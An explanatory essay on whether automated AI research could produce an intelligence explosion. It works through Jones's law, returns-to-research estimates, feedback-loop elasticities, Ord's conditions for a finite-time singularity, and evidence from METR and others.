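Chan and colleagues work through an accelerating case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. Here *r* is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on how often software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, it must double 3.32 times, which requires *A* to double about 8.5 times (3.32 / 0.39). They round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months. By then, AI research makes as much progress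 in five weeks as it did in a year at the start.

For a fading case, take λ = 0.8 and β = 1, so that *r* is 0.8. Each doubling of *A* now multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, and the next doubling takes about 15% longer. With the same first doubling of 4.5 months, the two cases compare as follows:

| Doubling | Software quality afterwards | Accelerating: months for this doubling | Accelerating: total months | Fading: months for this doubling | Fading: total months |
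|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4× | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 8× | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 32× | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 7 | 128× | 0.9 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 9 | 512× | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

The accelerating loop makes software 512 times better in under a year and a half, while the fading loop takes more than six years to produce the same improvement.

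The value of 1.40 for λ is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Ord and Tadepalli both treat λ as at most 1. The size of λ matters even if *r* stays the same, because *r* only shows whether progress accelerates, while the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β. If both of Chan and colleagues' exponents were half as large, their ratio would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and a tenfold increase in pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

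The starting speed also matters, and *r* doesn't measure it. Full automation could suddenly increase research effort before any feedback begins. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine AI replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. They guess that software progress would immediately become about eight times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. In their model, doubling the initial speed doubles the speed of everything afterwards.

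When *r* is below 1, the feedback loop can't sustain acceleration, but a fast enough start can still compress several years of progress into one. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Software doubles about 30 times in the first year, which they count as roughly five years of progress at the 2025 pace. The following year brings only about a year and a half's worth.

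### What the model assumes

The calculations above assume that AI does all the research, that the stock of computing hardware is fixed, that β and λ never change, and that one number can represent the quality of software. They also assume that every improvement feeds back immediately, although each cycle takes time in practice.

Holding hardware fixed makes sense for a software-driven explosion, but AI research also needs hardware to run experiments. Chan and colleagues leave this bottleneck out of their calculation for simplicity. Davidson and Houlden include it by treating research as a mixture of thinking and experimental compute, with an exponent α for the contribution of thinking. Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last. If α is 1, experiments impose no limit and the formula is the same as the rule used above. Using Davidson and Houlden's middle guess of 0.5 for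 α in the accelerating case reduces λα to 0.70, well below β, so each doubling takes 24% longer than the last instead of 24% less time. This calculation mixes parameters from two papers, so it isn't a forecast, but it shows how easily a compute bottleneck could reverse the result.

The exponents can't stay constant forever either. There is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, however good the software, so Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually. Davidson and Houlden model this by subtracting a fixed amount from *r* at every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero at the limit. If *r* started at 1.4 and the limit were 28 doublings away, *r* would lose 0.05 each time. Acceleration would end after eight doublings, but software would be 256 times better by then.

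Measuring quality with a single number is the hardest assumption to defend. Davidson and Houlden say that software has doubled when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when some other improvement speeds up AI progress by the same amount. This definition treats every gain in intelligence as equivalent to some number of extra workers. Tadepalli objects that, on this view, enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That conclusion is hard to believe. Ord similarly argues that if *A* measures only efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter. Still, a model in which human-level researchers only become more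 numerous can't show that any of them would exceed human abilities.

Jones's law also may not apply to such fast growth. In support of the law, Eth and Davidson point to solar panels and transistors, whose costs fell by a steady proportion each time cumulative production doubled, but they admit that most of their evidence is speculative or indirect. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

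### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to state a more general condition that doesn't require constant exponents. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If a bakery hires 10% more bakers but keeps the same oven, and bakes 4% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is about 0.4. If 10% more bread brings in 15% more profit, the elasticity of profit with respect to bread is about 1.5. The elasticity of profit with respect to bakers is the product of the two, about 0.6, so 10% more bakers bring in about 6% more profit.

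A feedback loop is a chain like this that leads back to where it started. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model of self-improving AI, algorithmic efficiency affects its own rate of improvement in two ways. One is direct, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The other, which they call the core feedback loop, runs through AI capabilities: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Let *s* be the elasticity of the direct effect, *a* the elasticity of capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and *b* the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to capabilities. Progress accelerates by itself when

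$$s + a \times b > 1$$

The threshold is 1 rather than 0 because growth is proportional. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, the monthly improvement must also be 1% larger to keep the same percentage growth. If it increases by more than that, growth accelerates. In ordinary industries, from farming to computer chips, *s* is well below 1 and there is no AI loop to add to it, so steady progress takes more and more research.

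Jones's law with full automation is a special case. When one quantity is proportional to a power of another, the elasticity is the exponent, so *s* is 1 − β. Research effort rises in proportion to software quality, so that elasticity is 1, and the rate of improvement responds to effort with an elasticity of λ. Adding λ to *s* gives 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. The sum is 1.39 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the fading one.

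Because the links are multiplied, one weak link can make the whole loop weak. If *a* is 2 but *b* is only 0.1, the core loop contributes 0.2, even if the gains in capability look impressive. There can also be other loops, such as when AI earns money that pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

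Elasticities can change as AI improves, so a loop that accelerates today may not accelerate next year. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, an efficiency gain of 82%. Another tenfold improvement reduces the total only to 50.5, a further gain of 9%. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

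### Why full automation isn't enough

Eth and Davidson's toy model is a simple counterexample to Good's argument. In it, one AI does all the research and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months to write them. If the one after that needs 18 papers, four AIs take four and a half months. Progress slows even without human bottlenecks, because the work triples each time the workforce doubles.

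The result reverses if each doubling needs only 50% more papers than the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, and a little over 1.1 months. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce. Full automation ensures that better software means more research effort, but it can't ensure that the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

Full automation may not be necessary either. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. Progress can still accelerate if AI both becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do and learns new ones fast enough. If it only became more efficient, a growing number of AI systems would have to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks, while learning new tasks without becoming more efficient would spread the same computing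 hardware over more and more work.

The efficiency condition is the familiar λ > β, provided that doubling software quality doubles the amount of AI labour. The condition for learning new tasks is

$$\lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

μ measures how quickly the human-only share shrinks as software improves. σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. For example, if λ = 0.8, β = 0.6 and σ = 0.6, the efficiency condition holds, and the other condition requires μ to be above 0.3. Each doubling of software quality would then have to remove at least 19% of the tasks that still need a person.

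## Could progress become infinitely fast?

In theory, progress could become infinitely fast. In the accelerating example above, the first doubling of software quality took 4.5 months and each later one took about 76% as long as the one before. Because the times shrink by a fixed proportion, they have a finite sum of 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months. The first nine doublings take 17.3 months, and infinitely many more fit into the remaining seven weeks. By month 19, software quality has passed every finite level, so the example ends in a finite-time singularity.

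Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers who use such equations typically assume that they will break down before that date. But the equations could still be right for most of the rise, so the source of the infinity matters. In a paper published in August 2026, Ord traces it largely to an unrealistic assumption about time.

### Why the usual equation runs to infinity

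When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, Jones's law reduces to

$$\text{rate of improvement} = c \times A^{g}$$

where *c* is a constant and *g*, the growth exponent, is the 1 + λ − β that Ord calls *r*. In the accelerating example, *g* is 1.39. Growth is exponential if *g* is exactly 1, but if *g* is even slightly higher, there is a finite-time singularity.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) calculated when quality would become infinite. If quality starts at 1 and initially rises at a rate of 1 per year, it becomes infinite after one year with an exponent of 2, ten years with 1.1, and a hundred years with 1.01. Any exponent above 1 eventually produces an infinity, though it takes longer the closer the exponent is to 1.

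So in this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that in other equations, such growth can stay finite forever. The time *A* takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times needed for each small gain along the way. If those times shrink quickly enough, the total is finite. If the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* × log(*A*), they shrink a little too slowly for that. The number of digits in *A* then grows exponentially, so *A* itself grows far faster than exponentially but is still finite on every date.

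Ord suggests this might happen if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many colleagues it has, because they learn a little from each other. Kurzweil had already preferred an equation of this form, despite being the person most associated with the word "singularity". He objected that "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. Ord admits that the range of such equations is narrow, and that duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily push growth outside it. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

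### Each round takes time

The usual equation treats the feedback as continuous, but real feedback comes in steps. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to matter much, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

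Suppose quality starts at 1 and rises each month by the square of its current value. The continuous version of this rule has a growth exponent of 2 and reaches infinity at the end of the first month. In monthly steps, quality goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of steps fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

To reach infinity, the rounds themselves have to get shorter. Ord proves that a finite-time singularity requires two things, and that together they are sufficient:

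- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- Capability must eventually pass every finite level if the rounds continue forever.

Without the first condition, only finitely many rounds are complete by any given date, so capability is still finite. Without the second, even infinitely many rounds leave capability below some limit. If both hold, all the rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability has passed every finite level by then.

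Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the rounds take 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these times has no limit, so there is no finite-time singularity even if each round multiplies capability by a huge and growing factor. Now suppose the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter. All the rounds together take about 101 months. Capability then reaches infinity within that time even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because the sum of those gains also has no limit.

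This makes doubling times a poor guide to whether a finite-time singularity is coming. In the example with monthly steps, the fifth round contains almost 11 doublings, so the average doubling time has dropped below three days, although each round still takes a month. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, similarly warns that a larger gain in one generation needn't make the next generation arrive sooner.

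### A race to infinity, with a speed limit

In one of the earliest models of an intelligence explosion, generation times do shrink. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI theorist Solomonoff (1985) imagined computers doing the research that leads to better computers. He assumed that human researchers halved the cost of computing every four years. He reasoned that once artificial research capacity matched human capacity, the next halving would take only two years.

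The date of Solomonoff's "infinity point" depended on spending. The point came after about four and a half years if a year's budget could initially buy as much research capacity as the whole human computer-science community. With a tenth of that budget it took 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and predicted only that capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

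Ord gives a simpler version. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Even an endless series of these doublings would take only four years in total. But the eighteenth doubling would have to take about eight minutes, including the design and manufacture of new chips.

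Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month, which is still very optimistic for new hardware. The two versions match for the first five doublings and then separate:

| Doubling | Computer speed afterwards | No limit: months for this doubling | No limit: total months | One-month minimum: months for this doubling | One-month minimum: total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
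| 2 | 4× | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 8× | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 4 | 16× | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 32× | 1.5 | 46.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64× | 0.75 | 47.25 | 1 | 47.5 |
| 7 | 128× | 0.38 | 47.63 | 1 | 48.5 |
| 18 | 262,144× | 0.0002 | just under 48 | 1 | 59.5 |

With the minimum, growth settles after about 3.9 years into one doubling a month, or roughly 4,000-fold a year. There is no finite-time singularity, but by the end of the fifth year computers are more than 260,000 times faster than at the start. Showing that progress can't become infinitely fast therefore does very little to rule out an intelligence explosion in the weaker sense.

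Progress could be dangerous even if it didn't keep accelerating. Ord considers AI that makes research ten times faster, so that each year brings a decade of progress at the human pace, and he thinks this would already introduce many of the dangers. For example, a company three months ahead of its rival would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the human pace, and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to study each new level of capability.

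### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. Some feedback loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, the program that supplies a model with tools and instructions. Others take months, such as improving pretraining, or decades, such as replacing the light-based process for printing advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly if the slower parts stayed the same. AI could greatly shorten the slower loops, but each would probably still have a minimum time, such as the length of a training run.

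If so, an explosion might go through four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. Then AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

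The third phase assumes that each round improves capability by the same percentage, which Ord finds plausible but doesn't derive. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear once generation times stopped falling. If the percentage gains kept increasing, as in the example that went from 1 to over 3 million in five months, growth would continue to accelerate. A minimum generation time prevents a finite-time singularity, but it doesn't determine how fast capability grows.

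It also doesn't determine the height of the ceiling. An explosion could end before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, and Ord lists several lower ceilings. The solar system has a limited supply of energy and matter. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best algorithm for the same amount of compute. Training data may lack essential information about some subjects, especially knowledge that is hard to put into words. The process could also stop earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it, or because the system becomes too complex to improve. Even a perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and could still lose a sufficiently unfair game.

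Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels. One that stopped for lack of useful training data could leave machines far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others.

### Infinite on which scale?

Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings. A finite-time singularity, in which a quantity becomes infinite by a specific date, depends less on the scale. If a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. But the singularity can disappear on a scale that has a maximum.

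Suppose a machine fails at 5% of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. At first it completes an average of 20 tasks per failure. After four months it completes 100, and after five months it never fails, so the number is infinite. This steady improvement looks like a finite-time singularity when measured in tasks per failure, but the success rate simply rises from 95% to 100%. Ord compares this to a well-known mistake in physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, contained an infinity at the hole's outer edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from their choice of coordinates.

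METR's time horizon could behave in the same way, because a model that succeeded at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* measures horizons relative to human performance and has already produced an absurd figure, equal to about 840,000 years. Its formula divides by a quantity that shrinks to zero as models catch up with people, so the horizon shoots up at that point.

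Even an infinite horizon would show only that a model was reliable at the kinds of task tested. Ord points out that such a model might still be unable to learn continually, learn from a few examples or think creatively. Horizons also vary between activities. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision than for software work, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued, but METR's staff didn't consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

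The same problem affects algorithmic efficiency, which many models of an explosion track. If it became infinite, a laboratory could run unlimited AI researchers on its existing chips. Ord doubts that this would be enough for tasks where nobody has a reliable way to score the answers. Efficiency could therefore reach a finite-time singularity without producing machines that exceed people at everything.

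### What a few months of data can show

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would grow about 310-fold in the first year but would never become infinite. In the usual equation, by contrast, a growth rate that keeps rising with capability leads to infinite capability in a finite time.

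Growth toward infinity can just as easily be mistaken for exponential growth. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, describes a model in which computers produce all new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Its curve is heading for infinity, but he notes that at one stage it "might be mistaken for exponential".

Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers already know the form of the equation. Whether growth reaches a finite-time singularity depends on its whole future path, and faster growth later can make up for a slow period. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. However, small differences near that threshold lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are rough.

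Measuring progress by time horizon can also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This uncertainty also affects forecasts. In one model that METR discusses, changing a single parameter for how quickly horizon growth speeds up can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

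METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Responding to that assessment in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) offers what she calls a "naive extrapolation" in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. Ord's theorem doesn't contradict her, since superintelligence doesn't require infinite growth, but a short record can't establish that the acceleration will keep compounding.

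Ord recommends watching how elasticities change and how far generation times can fall. He suggests governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

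## Do discoveries get harder faster than AI can help?

Discoveries in AI get harder to make, but nobody has measured the effect well enough to say whether AI that does research could overcome it. Once AI does all the research, progress can keep accelerating only if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Most recent estimates of *r* for AI centre a little above 1, but they have wide margins of error, and there is good reason to suspect that they are too high.

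### The record in other fields

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the standard study of this question, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?". They compared how fast several fields improved with how much research went into them. In computer chips, farming and drug development, keeping the same pace took more and more research. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because research effort rose about 18-fold.

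That doesn't rule out a feedback loop. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, so *r* was about 5. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have sped up enormously. But a value from one field is a poor guide to another. For the US economy as a whole, the same calculation gives an *r* of only about a third, because research effort grew roughly three times as fast as productivity.

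The chip figure is probably too generous for AI software, because Bloom's team measured research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues note that *r* is lower if only the labour increases, as it would in a software-driven explosion.

### Counting the researchers

The simplest way to estimate *r*, which Bloom's team used, is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this with more careful statistical methods, including two that it introduces to allow for random fluctuations, and applies them to the US economy, computer chess and other kinds of software. The chess data cover Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024. The output is how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one.

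The input is harder to choose. It could be the few people who work on the leading chess programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. Suppose a program's efficiency doubles every two years, the small group doubles every two years and the large group doubles every four. Then *r* is 1 if we count the small group and 2 if we count the large one. Ideas also arrive from outside the field. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers adopted neural networks, and a count of chess programmers leaves out most of the research behind those networks. Bloom's team gave up on the price of light for a similar reason, because they couldn't add up all the research that went into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

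Erdil and colleagues tested measures of research effort against the record of progress. Often, none of the measures predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Effort surely makes some difference, so this result mainly shows how little we can learn about *r* from such records, however good the statistics.

Eth and Davidson drew a firmer conclusion from similar material. They compared evidence on the rate of progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. Software probably improved faster than the workforce grew, which puts *r* above 1. However, this comparison treats researchers as the only input. Eth and Davidson discuss limited compute as an obstacle to a future explosion, but their comparison can't show how much past progress came from increases in compute.

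Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates later in 2025 in the essay "The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments". They measured effort by the number of different people who had published papers in a field. As Chan and colleagues report, the essay's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

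The data are compatible with both ends of the widest interval, an *r* of 0.38 and an *r* of 2.71, which imply very different rates of progress. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, then with an *r* of 0.38 each doubling of software quality would take about three times as long as the one before, and progress would soon become very slow. With an *r* of 2.71, each doubling would take about 65% as long as the one before, so progress would speed up.

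### Better ideas or more chips?

The strongest reason to distrust these estimates is that the compute used to train notable models rose about fourfold a year over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. This could explain why λ in the earlier accelerating example, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, is oddly high at 1.40. If researchers and chips multiply each other's effects, counting only the researchers means attributing the effect of both to them.

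Some ideas also work much better with more hardware. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same score. Most of the newer components reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even allowing generously for untested improvements, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

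The missing gains came mostly from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. When Gundlach's team trained both types of network to a modest level of accuracy, the transformer needed about eight times less computation than the LSTM. At a higher level of accuracy it needed 29 times less, and the team estimated that it would need about 77 times less at the scale of notable models in 2017.

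The saving grew from eightfold to 77-fold without any new idea, because the same invention saved more as training runs grew. Estimates of algorithmic progress include that increase as better software, but it would stop in a software-driven explosion, where the stock of chips is fixed. Chan and colleagues therefore expect *r* to be lower on fixed compute than the historical record suggests.

On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could reconstruct to the two changes. That figure covers only pretraining and depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in their experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model. But scale would still matter unless the extrapolation were badly wrong, because the transformer's advantage nearly quadrupled within the range they tested.

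Cunningham and colleagues accept this evidence as conclusive and use a deliberately extreme formula to show what it could mean for self-improvement. In their formula, capability equals *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the amount of training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Automated researchers could therefore discover better algorithms that their company has too little compute to benefit from.

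Cunningham and colleagues also give a counterargument. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have large training runs. A company with growing budgets has little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed stock of chips, though academic researchers already do this to some extent because they can't afford the largest runs. If AI systems had to improve themselves on fixed hardware, they might look for such methods and find many, but nobody knows how many exist because the best-funded laboratories have never had to look for them.

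The choice of what to count as software progress matters enormously. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how much more efficient AI training becomes each year. They assume that research effort, which for them includes experimental compute as well as people, triples each year. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives these values of *r*:

| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
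|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5× | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 |
| 3× | Pretraining, ignoring differences of scale | 1.00 |
| 3.5× | The whole development process, lower estimate | 1.14 |
| 10× | The whole development process, higher estimate | 2.10 |

### Why the true value could be higher

The last two rows of the table suggest one reason estimates could be too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining, so they miss the gains from post-training and better tools for agents, which have become a large part of AI progress.

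They also measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI systems a company can put to work on research depends on the cost of running one. That cost may be falling faster. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which the price of reaching a given score on various tests fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Much of the fall came from better software, and part from cheaper hardware. Chan and colleagues add that smarter researchers may be worth more than any number of extra ones, in which case gains in capability would increase research effort by more than the standard models assume.

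AI systems doing research might also get in each other's way less than people do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times as much research effort in a year would make that year's research only about 30 times faster, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74 in Jones's law. A rapidly growing field has to hire less able people, which is one reason for the shortfall, but the hundredth copy of an AI system is as able as the first. If λ were 1 for AI and ideas got harder to find at the same rate, an *r* of 0.8 measured from human research would become about 1.08. A modest difference between people and machines could therefore move the estimate across the threshold.

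Returns to AI research effort could also diminish faster than returns to human effort, although historical estimates of *r* assume they are the same. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR paid for an AI agent to look for ways to speed up the training and compared its progress with that of human labour, which cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agent found its first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped finding new ones after spending a few thousand dollars. Its returns diminished much faster than those of human effort, though this was a single run on one narrow task.

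### How strong is the loop today?

The estimates so far are for a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They calculate how one doubling of algorithmic efficiency carries through the loop.

Judging by the past relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The better model then helps researchers get more done. With an *r* of about 1, as in the middle row of the table, research effort has to double to double efficiency again. So the loop sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points is enough to double research effort, or roughly 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to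 the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research roughly 15% more productive.

To estimate how much each point speeds up research, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies then hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 4.5 points increase research effort by a little under 50%, and each doubling of efficiency leads to only a little over half of another doubling. AI is speeding up AI research, but the effect would fade without more people and chips.

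Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, since it comes from the staff's own impressions. Even if it is right, it measures how much faster people do their tasks. Research also depends on things like experiments, so total research effort should rise by less. Both problems suggest the true figure is below 9%.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the value of a point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the first 12 of the 16 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would be worth 19%, well above the threshold. The calculation therefore can't show that the loop was too weak at the end of the period. Chan and colleagues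 accept that the gains haven't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

The threshold is no more certain than the 9%. If the efficiency of the largest models grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the required gain rises from 15% to about 18% per point. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the required gain drops to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year and efficiency hasn't sped up to match, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher. Because so many inputs are uncertain, the result is only weak evidence that the loop didn't sustain itself over this period, and we can't infer much from it about next year.

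### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reaches a more sceptical conclusion with the same model. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he says the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The fourfold gain at Anthropic would imply a factor of only about 1.8. With the other numbers unchanged, Naam's range would require AI to be making researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey estimated their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. Most of the disagreement about how close the loop is to sustaining itself could therefore come from different estimates of how much AI helps.

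Naam also argues more generally that AI research faces diminishing returns. As it gets harder, each improvement in AI should speed it up by less, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last. They too conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

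However, whether returns seem to diminish depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose a model scores 130 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and every doubling of training compute adds 4.5 points. The first 4.5 points take as much extra compute as the original training run used, the next 4.5 take twice that amount and the next take four times. On a graph of the score against compute, the curve flattens, so returns seem to be diminishing. If the horizontal axis shows the number of doublings instead, the same data form a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the score. Each doubling of compute then multiplies capability by about 90, and the curve gets steeper as compute grows.

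These graphs are all correct, but they can't show whether self-improvement would speed up or fade. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether Jones's law should use a measure of progress, its logarithm or its exponential, and the choice changes the value of *r*. Whether a curve is flattening or steep is therefore poor evidence for or against an explosion.

This objection does not undermine Naam's estimate of the loop's strength. If you stretch the scale for capability, each improvement in algorithms adds more units of capability, but each unit helps researchers correspondingly less. As Cunningham and colleagues note, the two effects cancel out when multiplied, so the loop's strength is the same on every scale. The estimate's accuracy still depends on its inputs, and Naam says that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

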